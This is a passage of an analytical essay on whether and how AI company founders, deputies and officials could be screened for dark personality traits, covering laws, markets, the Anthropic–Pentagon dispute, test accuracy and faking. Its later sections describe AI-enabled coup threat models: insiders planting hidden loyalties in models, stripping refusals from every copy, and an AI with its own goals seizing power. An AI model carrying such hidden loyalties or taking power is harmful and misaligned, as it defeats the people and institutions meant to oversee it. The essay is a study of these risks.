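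Legislators have struggled to pass rules much milder than a fitness test for founders. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes that requirement. Compulsory outside audits dropped out of the final California and New York laws, although Illinois has since adopted them. A fitness test would probably meet even more resistance, because it would threaten the people who decide how much their companies spend on lobbying.

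### Legislatures and state officials

A legislature has the most power to impose a test, because it can require a licence to train or sell a powerful model and make the licence depend on who controls the company. OpenAI publicly supported licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. But a founder can lobby against the law or threaten to move abroad, and legislators who fear losing a race with China may listen.

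One licensing law already happens to cover the owner of an AI developer. SpaceX's satellite internet service needs radio licences from the Federal Communications Commission, and the Communications Act lets the commission consider an applicant's character. In practice, the commission mostly considers whether the applicant has committed serious crimes or misled it. Congress could use this precedent to write a similar clause into AI law.

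States could act even if the FRONTIER Act passed. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. A fitness test for owners is none of these, so a state could argue that it was still free to adopt one. The bill would also preserve states' rules about their own purchases. California could refuse to buy AI from any company whose chief executive hadn't passed an assessment, though losing one state's business might have little effect on a company worth a trillion dollars.

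State attorneys general have their greatest power over charities, and California's attorney general used that power to obtain the state's agreement with OpenAI. They can also sue individuals. In 2020 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group chartered in the state, and Wayne LaPierre, who had led it for almost three decades. LaPierre said he had acted in good faith. The association called the case political, and James had called the association a terrorist organisation while running for office. In 2024 a jury found that LaPierre had misused the association's money, and a judge barred him from its leadership for ten years. A state can therefore remove an entrenched leader, but in this case it took four years and proof of financial misconduct. The same powers would be much less useful against Meta or SpaceX, which no charity controls.

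### Exchanges, investors, lenders and insurers

Nasdaq's rules let it refuse or remove a company because a senior officer, director or large shareholder has a history of regulatory misconduct. This conduct test covers controlling owners, and an exchange could extend it. But exchanges compete for listings. For decades the New York Stock Exchange refused to list companies whose shares had unequal votes. When General Motors issued a second class of shares in 1984, the exchange stopped enforcing the rule rather than risk losing companies to its rivals.

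The Securities and Exchange Commission then tried to set a minimum standard for every exchange, but a federal court struck down its rule in 1990. The court held that Congress hadn't given the regulator power over how companies divide votes among shareholders. If only one exchange tested founders, it would face the same competition, and the regulator might need a new law to require every exchange to test them.

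Large investors have had no more success. In 2017, S&P Dow Jones, which runs the S&P 500 index, stopped admitting companies with several share classes, but it reversed that decision in 2023. SpaceX kept all the main terms that the pension funds objected to in their letter.

According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, Senator Bernie Sanders has suggested a public fund that would receive half the shares of large AI companies. Even that stake might not let the fund impose a test on their leaders. If SpaceX doubled its number of shares and gave the fund all the new ones, with one vote each, Musk's share of the votes would fall from about 82 percent to about 68 percent. The fund would need shares with special rights to reject him as leader.

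Lenders can attach almost any condition to a loan, and AI companies owe a great deal. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's listing documents revealed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. But a lender mainly wants repayment and may see a famous founder as the best guarantee of it. Loan agreements more often protect the lender in case the founder leaves than address the founder's character.

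Insurers have a financial reason to want leaders assessed, because they pay when directors get sued. They could charge a company less if it had its leaders assessed. But a rich enough founder can do without insurers. In 2020 Tesla decided that insurance for its directors and officers cost too much, and Musk agreed to cover them himself. Tesla said this wouldn't impair the directors' independence. Insurers would also struggle to price the worst outcomes, since a catastrophe big enough to justify screening could bankrupt them.

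None of these private bodies appears to have asked the leader of a major AI company to take a personality assessment.

### Staff and foreign governments

Staff can threaten to leave, but OpenAI's staff used that threat in 2023 to bring a chief executive back. Staff are probably more useful as witnesses to a leader's conduct, though AI companies have sometimes discouraged them from speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and under its terms those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The company dropped the terms after journalists reported them, and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

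The law is only a partial remedy. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post from the Canary Institute, which comments on AI bills, the FRONTIER Act has no such protection, although an earlier draft did. Rules of this kind tend to cover warnings about dangerous models, so they might not protect an employee who reports that the chief executive humiliates people and lies to the board.

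Foreign governments could impose a common test if the countries that host the chip supply chain agreed to refuse to supply any developer whose owner hadn't passed it. Most founders couldn't escape this by moving, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Coordinated refusal is possible, since the Netherlands and Japan joined the United States in restricting exports of chip equipment to China in 2023.

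This leverage would be far harder to use against an American founder, because the US government could retaliate with tariffs or withhold its own technology. Taiwan also depends on the United States for its defence. Governments have acted together against individual owners, mainly through sanctions. Roman Abramovich had already put Chelsea football club up for sale when Britain froze his assets in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. He could then sell the club only on terms the government approved. He denied the close ties to Vladimir Putin that Britain alleged. But those governments were punishing alleged links to an enemy state, and they would find it much harder to agree on a standard of character.

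### Why timing matters

All of these ways of imposing a test become weaker as a company grows. A founder with three employees and no money needs a first investor and may accept an unusual condition to get one. Ten years later, the same founder may hold a majority of the votes and employ several thousand people who own shares, and the government may depend on the company's product.

AI laws mostly apply late in this process. The main duties in California and New York begin once a developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would have to register only after it had spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over three years. A developer can become very valuable before then. *Congress moves at tech pace* says Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, was worth $32 billion. The FRONTIER Act's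 basic reporting duties would apply to any company that trained a large enough model, whatever its revenue, but its ownership rules would not.

Testing founders early is difficult because nobody knows which start-ups will matter. If one in 1,000 ends up building very powerful AI, testing every founder means 999 assessments for each useful one. A condition that takes effect only when a company reaches a set threshold would avoid most of these assessments. An investor could write into the first funding agreement that the founder must pass an assessment before the company trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold these US laws use, or lose the extra votes. Most founders would never reach the threshold, so they would have little reason to object. Those who expected to reach it might go to another investor, unless a law or an industry-wide contract made the clause standard.

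It is too late to impose a test at two of the leading companies, SpaceX and Anthropic. Both have already gone public, which was probably the last time they needed many new investors to accept their rules. OpenAI's planned listing is one of the few such moments left.

### The US government as gatekeeper in 2026

The US government showed in 2026 that it can stop an AI company when it wants to. It had opposed most AI regulation over the previous year, but its position shifted after Anthropic restricted access to a model called Mythos in April because the model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework under which companies can let the government examine models before release. Five developers also have agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, according to CSIS. None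 of these arrangements covers the people who run the companies.

On 12 June the government went further and used export controls to block anyone who wasn't a US citizen from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic withdrew both, which may be the only way to comply for a company that can't check every user's citizenship. Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government also asked OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 model. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, published by ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules, calls the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme".

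So a government can halt a leading developer's best products within days, no matter who controls the company's votes. Officials could in principle have told Anthropic that its models would stay offline until its chief executive took an assessment. Nothing suggests that they considered this, and a court might well have found that the export laws don't allow such a condition. But the company would have been under great pressure to agree.

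The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how officials can use such power for other purposes. In February 2026 President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of endangering national security, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon remove Anthropic's Claude models from its systems and bar their use in defence work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to back down over concerns that the military could use the models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, according to the Associated Press report *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

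The Pentagon made its two designations under separate legal powers, and the courts have so far disagreed about them. In August a federal judge in California held that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national-security work that the department considered its contracts to authorise.

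The government's concern is serious, because an army can't easily rely on software that its supplier might alter in a crisis. The ruling also comes close to judging fitness, because it let officials act on what they feared a company's leaders might do, much as the same court let bank regulators do in 1991. But the company says officials acted because its leaders refused to remove safeguards. Someone screening for cautious AI leaders might have counted that refusal in their favour.

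The technology industry and legal scholars have criticised the ruling. The trade association CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that it widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for using a dictionary to define key terms when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November.

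### Who vets the vetters

If a callous founder is dangerous, so is a callous official who can remove founders. Someone should therefore vet the official, and someone else should vet that person, which creates a regress problem. In the United States, the chain soon reaches the president, whom nobody screens. The president appoints the commerce secretary, who under the FRONTIER Act would appoint a new under secretary to license the verifiers.

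*Congress moves at tech pace* calls the under secretary "an at-will appointee with no budget", because the job would have no fixed term and the bill provides no money. It compares this arrangement with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks until January 2025, when a departmental memo dissolved it during an investigation. It adds that a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 ended the legal protections that had kept presidents from dismissing the heads of independent agencies at will.

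Passing a law doesn't solve this, because presidents also decide how to enforce laws. In 2024 Congress ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American operations of the video app TikTok or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. Trump then repeatedly told officials not to enforce it while he arranged a sale, which closed a year after the deadline. A president could likewise decline to enforce a testing law against a friendly founder who had failed the test.

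Some possible gatekeepers are further from the president than others.

| Who might impose a test | Whom they answer to | How a US president could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency or the Pentagon | The president, through a department head | Dismiss the official or drop the case |
| State regulator or attorney general | A governor or the state's voters | Sue the state, or sign a law that overrides it |
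| Stock exchange | Its owners and the federal markets regulator | Appoint different commissioners |
| Pension fund | Its trustees and members | Very little, for a state or city fund |
| Lender or insurer | Its shareholders and its own regulators | Put pressure on federal bank regulators |
| Staff | The founder who employs them | Very little |
| Foreign governments | Their own voters or rulers | Threaten tariffs or export bans |

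The states look like the best compromise between power and independence. But according to CSIS, the administration has already created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding.

### Soviet psychiatry

If the people who judge mental fitness answer to the rulers, they may declare the rulers' critics ill, as happened in the Soviet Union. From the 1960s, Soviet psychiatrists confined some dissidents to hospitals, often with a diagnosis of "sluggish schizophrenia". Andrei Snezhnevsky, the country's most influential psychiatrist, had developed this diagnosis for an illness so mild and slow that a patient could seem normal for years. Psychiatrists counted "reformist delusions", or an obsession with truth and justice, among its signs, so they could treat criticism of the government as a symptom.

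Soviet psychiatrists examined Pyotr Grigorenko, a general who campaigned for the Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin had deported, twice in 1969. Psychiatrists in Tashkent found him sane. The authorities then sent him to the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, which worked closely with the security police, and its doctors declared him mentally ill. He spent most of the next five years in psychiatric hospitals. Semyon Gluzman, a young psychiatrist who helped write a report concluding that Grigorenko was healthy, went to a labour camp. After Grigorenko reached the United States, psychiatrists there examined him at his request and found no mental illness.

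The psychiatrists had training and published descriptions of the illness, and some probably believed it was real. The World Psychiatric Association condemned the abuse in 1977. The Soviet psychiatric society left the association in 1983, facing expulsion, and returned in 1989 after admitting that abuses had occurred.

An AI founder who failed a test would lose votes or a job but, unlike a dissident confined by Soviet psychiatrists, would stay free, rich and able to complain in public. Soviet psychiatrists also worked almost entirely against people with little power, while screening is meant for people with a great deal. But a government that controls the examiners can use them against the powerful or the powerless. A founder who refuses to help with surveillance could be given a damaging label as easily as a general who defends the Crimean Tatars.

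### Making a refusal harder to abuse

The usual reply to the regress problem is to divide the power to appoint the vetters, so that no single person chooses them all. In Italy, for example, parliament, the president and the senior judges each choose a third of the Constitutional Court's 15 members.

A simple model shows how much using several independent vetters might help. Suppose each appointing body has a 20 percent chance of choosing someone who will do a politician's or a founder's bidding. With one vetter, the risk of a corrupt decision is 20 percent. With five vetters from five independent bodies and a majority vote, three would have to be corrupt, and the risk falls to about 6 percent. If a refusal takes four votes out of five, the chance that corrupt vetters can remove an innocent founder is under 1 percent. But two corrupt vetters could then protect a dangerous founder, and the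 chance of having at least two is 26 percent, so whoever sets the threshold has to decide which mistake is worse.

The model also assumes independence, which is hard to arrange. Iran's Guardian Council formally has two sources of members, but the Supreme Leader influences both. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that congressional leaders could not appoint members of an agency that enforces federal law, so a federal panel could not simply copy Italy's. A state could copy it more easily. Congress might instead let judges appoint some members, or have officials draw names at random from a list of qualified people.

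Published standards would limit what the vetters could do. ARI (2026) complains that the administration has been preventing releases of powerful models on "unspecified criteria", which leaves a company unable to tell whether it has a safety problem or a political one. The Soviet diagnosis shows that publishing criteria isn't enough if they are vague, which is another reason to judge leaders by their conduct.

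Courts are the remaining protection, but a limited one. In Anthropic's cases, a judge found that one designation was retaliation, a finding no Soviet court made for Grigorenko. But the other designation was still in force seven months after the dispute began, and judges generally defer to the executive on national security. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the law normally used to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

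A law on founders would also need to settle who controls the company during an appeal. A founder who kept voting control could spend a year replacing directors and moving staff elsewhere. If the founder lost it immediately, a government could sideline a critic for a year on a weak case. A court could instead give the votes to a neutral trustee until it ruled, with orders to keep the company running and make no irreversible decisions. At a company about to release a powerful model, it would be difficult to determine which decisions are irreversible.

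## What screening could accomplish below the top

A founder with most of the votes can refuse a personality test, but most of the people around that founder can't. Powerful leaders rely on deputies, directors, engineers and officials, and almost any of these people can be refused a post. Screening could keep out those who are dangerous themselves, and it might also surround a dangerous leader with people more willing to object.

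### Positions that someone can refuse to fill

Screening could most easily reach staff who train powerful models or have access to their weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and an engineer training the model might secretly teach it to favour one person. These employees apply for their jobs, so a company could check them as continuously as the military checks its missile crews. They could restrain a leader by refusing an order to build in such a loyalty, or by reporting it. But the leader usually employs the screeners too, and a founder who wanted obedient engineers could use the same assessment to reject those most likely to object.

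Senior deputies see more and are harder to replace. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left, and the third-ranking official, Robert Bork, then dismissed Cox. The resistance lasted only one evening, but the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned less than ten months later. Deputies who can't stop a leader can still alert others, which helps if someone else is able to act, as Congress and the courts were in Nixon's case. A test for dark traits would only partly identify people like Richardson, because a kind, honest person may still be unwilling to risk a job.

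Directors and trustees can do the most where they have the power to dismiss the chief executive, as they do at OpenAI and Anthropic. At a company with a controlling owner, a director who objects may lose their seat.

Some appointed officials need approval from the Senate, which is independent of the president. In 1989 it rejected John Tower, George H. W. Bush's choice for defence secretary, by 53 votes to 47, partly over reports of heavy drinking. Tower denied having a drinking problem and promised to give up alcohol if confirmed. Bush then had to find someone else. But a president can also rely on acting officials, or on White House advisers who don't need the Senate's approval.

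Screening comes closest to the top when it covers successors. When Vice President Spiro Agnew resigned in 1973, Nixon nominated Gerald Ford to replace him under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, which requires both houses of Congress to confirm the nominee. The FBI interviewed more than 1,000 people about Ford, and two congressional committees questioned him. He became president eight months after Congress confirmed him. He had gone through something like a clearance investigation, but only because he was first nominated for a lower office.

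Presidential candidates usually rely on people from their own campaign to vet running mates, and those people may look for the wrong things. In 1972 George McGovern dropped Thomas Eagleton after 18 days because Eagleton had been hospitalized for depression, which isn't a sign of dark traits. A company's board could do better by assessing everyone on its succession list years before a vacancy, although that wouldn't help if a founder could pass voting control to an heir.

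Founders are also within reach while they look for their first money, though they need only one lenient investor.

### A ceiling on the benefit

How much all this could achieve depends on coverage, the share of the total risk that lies in positions which a screening scheme can refuse to fill. If covered positions carry a fraction *c* of the risk, and the test turns away a fraction *s* of dangerous candidates, then

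reduction in risk ≤ *c* × *s*

Suppose covered positions carry 30 percent of the risk and the test screens out 60 percent of dangerous candidates. The risk then falls by at most 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percent. A perfect test would raise that maximum reduction to 30 percent. Doubling the share of risk covered, with the original test, would raise it to 36 percent, so screening founders and heads of state could reduce risk more than perfecting the test.

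Nobody has measured either number for AI. Coverage would be high if the main danger were a rogue engineer stealing a model, and low if it were a handful of chief executives and presidents.

The formula gives an upper limit because it rests on several generous assumptions. One is that the people who replace rejected candidates are harmless. If replacements are on average a quarter as dangerous as the people turned away, the 18 percent falls to 13.5 percent. Another is that rejected candidates do no harm elsewhere. A gifted engineer whom every large laboratory turns down might start a company and take a position that nobody can refuse them.

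The formula also counts every dangerous candidate as someone the test is designed to find. But people can be dangerous because of ideology or carelessness without being callous or sadistic. If only half of the dangerous candidates are high on dark traits, even a perfect test for those traits has an *s* of 0.5, and the ceiling falls to 15 percent. It would fall further if the test mostly missed the controlled, manipulative people who worry Althaus and Baumann most.

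In the other direction, the formula counts only the harm that people in covered positions would do themselves. If a well-chosen deputy would also stop a president from doing something terrible, screening deputies removes some of the risk the president poses. The ceiling holds only if *c* includes that part of the risk.

### Testing 1,000 candidates

A test can miss people who are high on a dark trait or wrongly flag people who are not, and the harm from each mistake depends on how many people are available for the post. Suppose 1,000 people apply for sensitive jobs and 50 of them are high on the trait. The test flags 70 percent of the 50 and clears 90 percent of the other 950.

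| | High on the trait | Not high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| Passed | 15 | 855 | 870 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 130 people flagged, or 27 percent, are high on the trait. Mistaken flags outnumber correct ones because harmless candidates far outnumber those high on the trait.

An employer with 100 vacancies can still benefit from the test. If it hired at random from all the applicants, about five of its new staff would be high on the trait. If it hired only from the 870 who passed, fewer than two would be. The 95 people wrongly flagged lose their chance at a job, which is unfair to them, but most can find work elsewhere and the employer has plenty of other candidates.

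With only one founder, there is no pool to choose from, so the test can only be used to reject. If the founder comes from a group in which 5 percent are high on the trait, a pass lowers the founder's estimated chance of being high on it to 1.7 percent, and the founder stays in charge. A flag raises that chance to 27 percent. If anyone has the power to remove the founder, they must then either ignore the result or remove someone who is probably not high on the trait and may be very good at the job.

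When the trait is rarer, false positives make up a larger share of the people flagged. At a prevalence of 2 percent, roughly the minimum that *What is malevolence?* gives for narcissistic personality disorder, the same test would flag 112 people out of 1,000, and 14 of them, or one in eight, would have the trait.

A second, independent test of equal accuracy would help. If the employer used it to retest the 130 people flagged in the first example, it would flag about 34 of them again, and 72 percent of those would be high on the trait. But anyone who passed either test would go through, so the two tests together would catch only about half of the 50 people who are high on the trait. Real tests also share some errors, since a candidate who charms one interviewer may well charm the next.

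A 27 percent chance that a flagged founder is dangerous may be far too high when that founder controls very powerful AI, which is a reason to supervise the founder more closely. It is a much weaker reason for dismissal, because a rule that removes roughly three harmless founders for each dangerous one would struggle to win support or survive an appeal. Closer supervision would also require someone able to impose it.

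### Faking when the job is at stake

Catching 70 percent would be optimistic for a questionnaire that people fill in to get a job. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) combined 20 studies in which the same people took a personality test twice, once as real applicants and once with little at stake. They gave moderately more flattering answers as applicants. The difference was larger when they took the test as applicants first, so estimates of faking depend partly on the order of the tests.

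Job applicants can score much higher than research participants on traits close to the opposite of the dark ones. Anglim et al. (2017) compared 1,613 job applicants with 1,613 people who took the same 200-item inventory for research. Applicants scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on honesty-humility and 1.06 higher on agreeableness. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the average applicant reported more honesty-humility than about 80 percent of the research group, and a cutoff that caught the lowest 5 percent of that group would catch only about 0.6 percent of the applicants. The two groups were different people, so part of the gap may be real.

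An employer can allow for exaggeration by comparing applicants with one another if they all exaggerate by the same amount, since their ranking doesn't change. But some exaggerate a lot and others not at all. Seitz and Ulitzsch (2026), in *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, cite a review which estimated that 30 percent of applicants fake, give or take 10 points. They analysed the answers of 1,824 job applicants with a statistical model that also took into account how long each answer took.

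The model classified about 49 percent of answers as honest. Another 26 percent looked like honest answers that the applicant had improved, and about 25 percent seemed to reflect only what would look good. About a third of the applicants appeared to answer honestly throughout. The purely faked answers were the fastest, at a median of 4.7 seconds, against 5.9 for honest ones and 6.5 for improved ones. A rule that treated slow answers as lies would therefore miss the most thorough fakers. These are inferences from patterns in the data, since nobody knows what the applicants were really like, and Seitz and Ulitzsch warn against relying on the model's classification of any single answer.

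Screening is least effective if the people it most needs to catch are also the ones who fake most. *To Fake or Not to Fake*, a study of job interviews, found that people low in honesty-humility were more willing to deceive the interviewer. Intelligence may matter too. In *Testing personality in student selection*, Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer (2025) tested 448 people in Austria before and during the admission exam for teacher training. More intelligent applicants inflated their emotional stability and conscientiousness more than others did. But the effect was small, and everything the researchers measured, including age, gender and motivation, together explained less than 7 percent of the differences in faking on any trait.

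The Austrian applicants raised their emotional stability scores by more than 0.9 standard deviations but their agreeableness scores by only about 0.2. The increase in agreeableness is far smaller than the gap that Anglim and his colleagues found for that trait. The applicants may already have been presenting themselves favorably in the first test, which they took while registering for the exam, or people who want to teach may have had less room to raise their scores. So the size of the problem for dark traits remains quite uncertain.

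Some psychologists think faking is harmless or even useful, because people who can work out what an employer wants may be good at the job. The psychologist Robert Tett rejects this view, which he considers a serious threat to the use of personality questionnaires in hiring. He is surely right when the aim is to keep dangerous people out of power, because a talent for telling people what they want to hear may help a salesperson but is also a large part of manipulation.

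Faked scores still have some value. Even among real applicants, those who report more honesty-humility later report somewhat less misconduct at work. But *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* explains that faking changes the ranking of candidates and so leads employers to hire the wrong ones. Test designers can make lying harder by having people choose between statements that sound equally good, such as "I keep my promises" and "I stay calm under pressure", though a candidate can still guess which virtue the employer cares about more.

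Physical reactions might be harder to control. Clare_Diane, a researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests measuring pupils. Most people's pupils widen within two seconds of seeing something distressing. In a study of men in secure psychiatric hospitals in Britain, the pupils of 25 men with high scores on one part of a psychopathy checklist widened less than those of 27 men with low scores. The muscles involved are involuntary, so she doubts that anyone could fake the response quickly enough. But she says the studies are too small to be useful on their own.

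Screening could also use colleagues' reports, and Clare_Diane's assessment of them supports screening below the top. People who work with a junior manager may speak fairly freely, but the more power someone has, the more their colleagues will fear being identified and punished for complaining. An employer would therefore learn more by interviewing the colleagues of a future deputy than those of a sitting chief executive, and more still by starting before the deputy had any power.

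### If AI replaces the people a leader needs

Screening subordinates can restrain a leader only while the leader needs subordinates. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove that need. Anyone who has tried to seize a country has needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers and civil servants, and they could refuse. In August 1991 hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but officers of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader could seize power without their cooperation.

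Davidson and his co-authors describe three main ways this could happen. A head of state might replace human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company might build hidden loyalties into systems that a government or an army later adopts. Or a small group might keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade or attack far better than anyone else could. The second needs only a few people inside the company, and the third might not need many more.

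An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the value of screening. Suppose a leader needs five people to help with some disastrous act, and any one of them could stop it by refusing. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 41 percent. If better selection doubles each person's chance to 20 percent, the chance of a refusal rises to 67 percent. If AI takes over three of the five jobs, the same improvement in the remaining two people raises the chance of a refusal only from 19 to 36 percent. If AI does all five jobs, nobody is left to refuse, and selecting better people has no effect on this risk.

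The example makes human resistance look more effective than it is, since a leader can replace people who refuse, as Nixon did. It also leaves out a risk of relying on AI. A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who seizes power this way has to trust the AI and can't easily use other people to control it. If the AI had goals of its own, it could take power for itself. That risk might make a cautious leader hesitate, but a leader high in psychopathy may be unusually willing to take risks, so it is least likely to deter the people screening is meant to stop.

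AI may not replace all these people before anyone changes the rules. Armies and ministries adopt technology slowly, and people may keep their formal powers after machines take over most of their work. Still, if Davidson and his co-authors are broadly right, screening subordinates as a check on leaders is most useful now and will become less so as AI improves.

### Two approvals and AI that refuses

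Institutions could respond by ensuring that no leader's order is enough by itself. For instance, a company could give one team control of training and another custody of the weights, and let neither release a model without the other. It could also require two people to approve any change to what a powerful model refuses to do.

Requiring a second approval can reduce the risk more than screening does. In the group of 1,000 candidates, a single approver picked at random has a 5 percent chance of being high on the trait. Screening lowers that to 1.7 percent. With two unscreened approvers, the chance that both are high is 0.25 percent, and screening them both lowers it to about 0.03 percent.

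Those figures assume that nobody chose the two approvers for their willingness to agree. If the leader appoints both, two may be little better than one. An honest approver can also fail by trusting a colleague and signing without checking the request. The second approver needs to report to someone other than the leader, such as a safety committee or an outside auditor, and to have enough time and knowledge to check the request. A founder with voting control could still abolish the arrangement unless a law or a contract with an outside party protected it.

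Developers could also build AI systems that refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. This would restore some of the hesitation that disappears when machines replace soldiers. The systems might even refuse more consistently than people do. Nixon went down the ranks until he found an official who would dismiss Cox, but a leader who asked a thousand copies of the same well-trained model should get much the same answer from all of them.

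The same uniformity is a weakness, because whoever controls the training can remove the refusal from every copy at once. Developers often keep research versions without the usual safeguards, and a leader might use one of those. Deciding what the system should refuse is also difficult. Troops who surround a parliament might be defending it or attacking it, and a government will not want its suppliers' software to decide which of its orders are lawful. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began with a much narrower disagreement about what a model should do.

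Refusals by AI systems therefore depend on a small group of people who train the systems, test them for hidden loyalties and guard the weights. These people are also among the easiest for an employer to screen. They would matter more if AI made soldiers and clerks less important, so a well-designed screening scheme might not lose as much coverage as Davidson's argument suggests. Coverage would still fall a long way if the founder could change the systems without their help, or if AI systems took over the training and testing.

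### Judging leaders or limiting them

Requiring two approvals would constrain kind and cruel leaders alike, so some people conclude that effort should go into such limits rather than into measuring character. The philosopher William MacAskill said in an interview quoted by Clare_Diane that he had come to place even more weight on governance, by which he meant oversight, feedback and incentives for good behaviour.

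Screening that reaches only 30 percent of the risk cuts the total risk by 18 percent. A limit that cut the risk by a fifth in every position, including the top ones, would reduce the total slightly more.

Limits also don't require anyone to detect a lie or label a harmless person dangerous. They cover leaders who passed every test but changed after years in power, and leaders who do terrible things out of sincere conviction.

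Clare_Diane agrees that governance matters but doubts that it can fully protect an organisation from a malevolent person. She cites a review of nonprofit scandals, which found that researchers had studied only organisation-level prevention, such as audits and internal controls, and had neglected measures aimed at individuals. A manipulative leader can mislead auditors, wear down a committee or persuade a board that the rules no longer fit. Advocates of measurement would rather keep such a person out than rely on everyone else to contain them for years.

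For sitting founders and presidents, the case for limits seems stronger than the case for screening. Screening can't reach most of them, and a limit doesn't require judging their personality. Someone must still have the power to impose the limit, and a founder with voting control may resist it as firmly as a test. But a legislature would probably find a limit easier to defend, because it could apply the same rule to every company without accusing anyone.

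For posts below the top, there is little reason to choose between limiting power and screening the people who hold it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, recommends both. It proposes spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties, so that no one can easily monopolise it. It also proposes making it more likely that the politicians and chief executives with the most power over AI are responsible, competent and accountable. The two approaches support each other, because limits need people to enforce them. Someone has to appoint the auditors, the trustees and the second person who must approve a change, and a leader who wants to escape a limit will try to fill those posts with people who won't enforce it.
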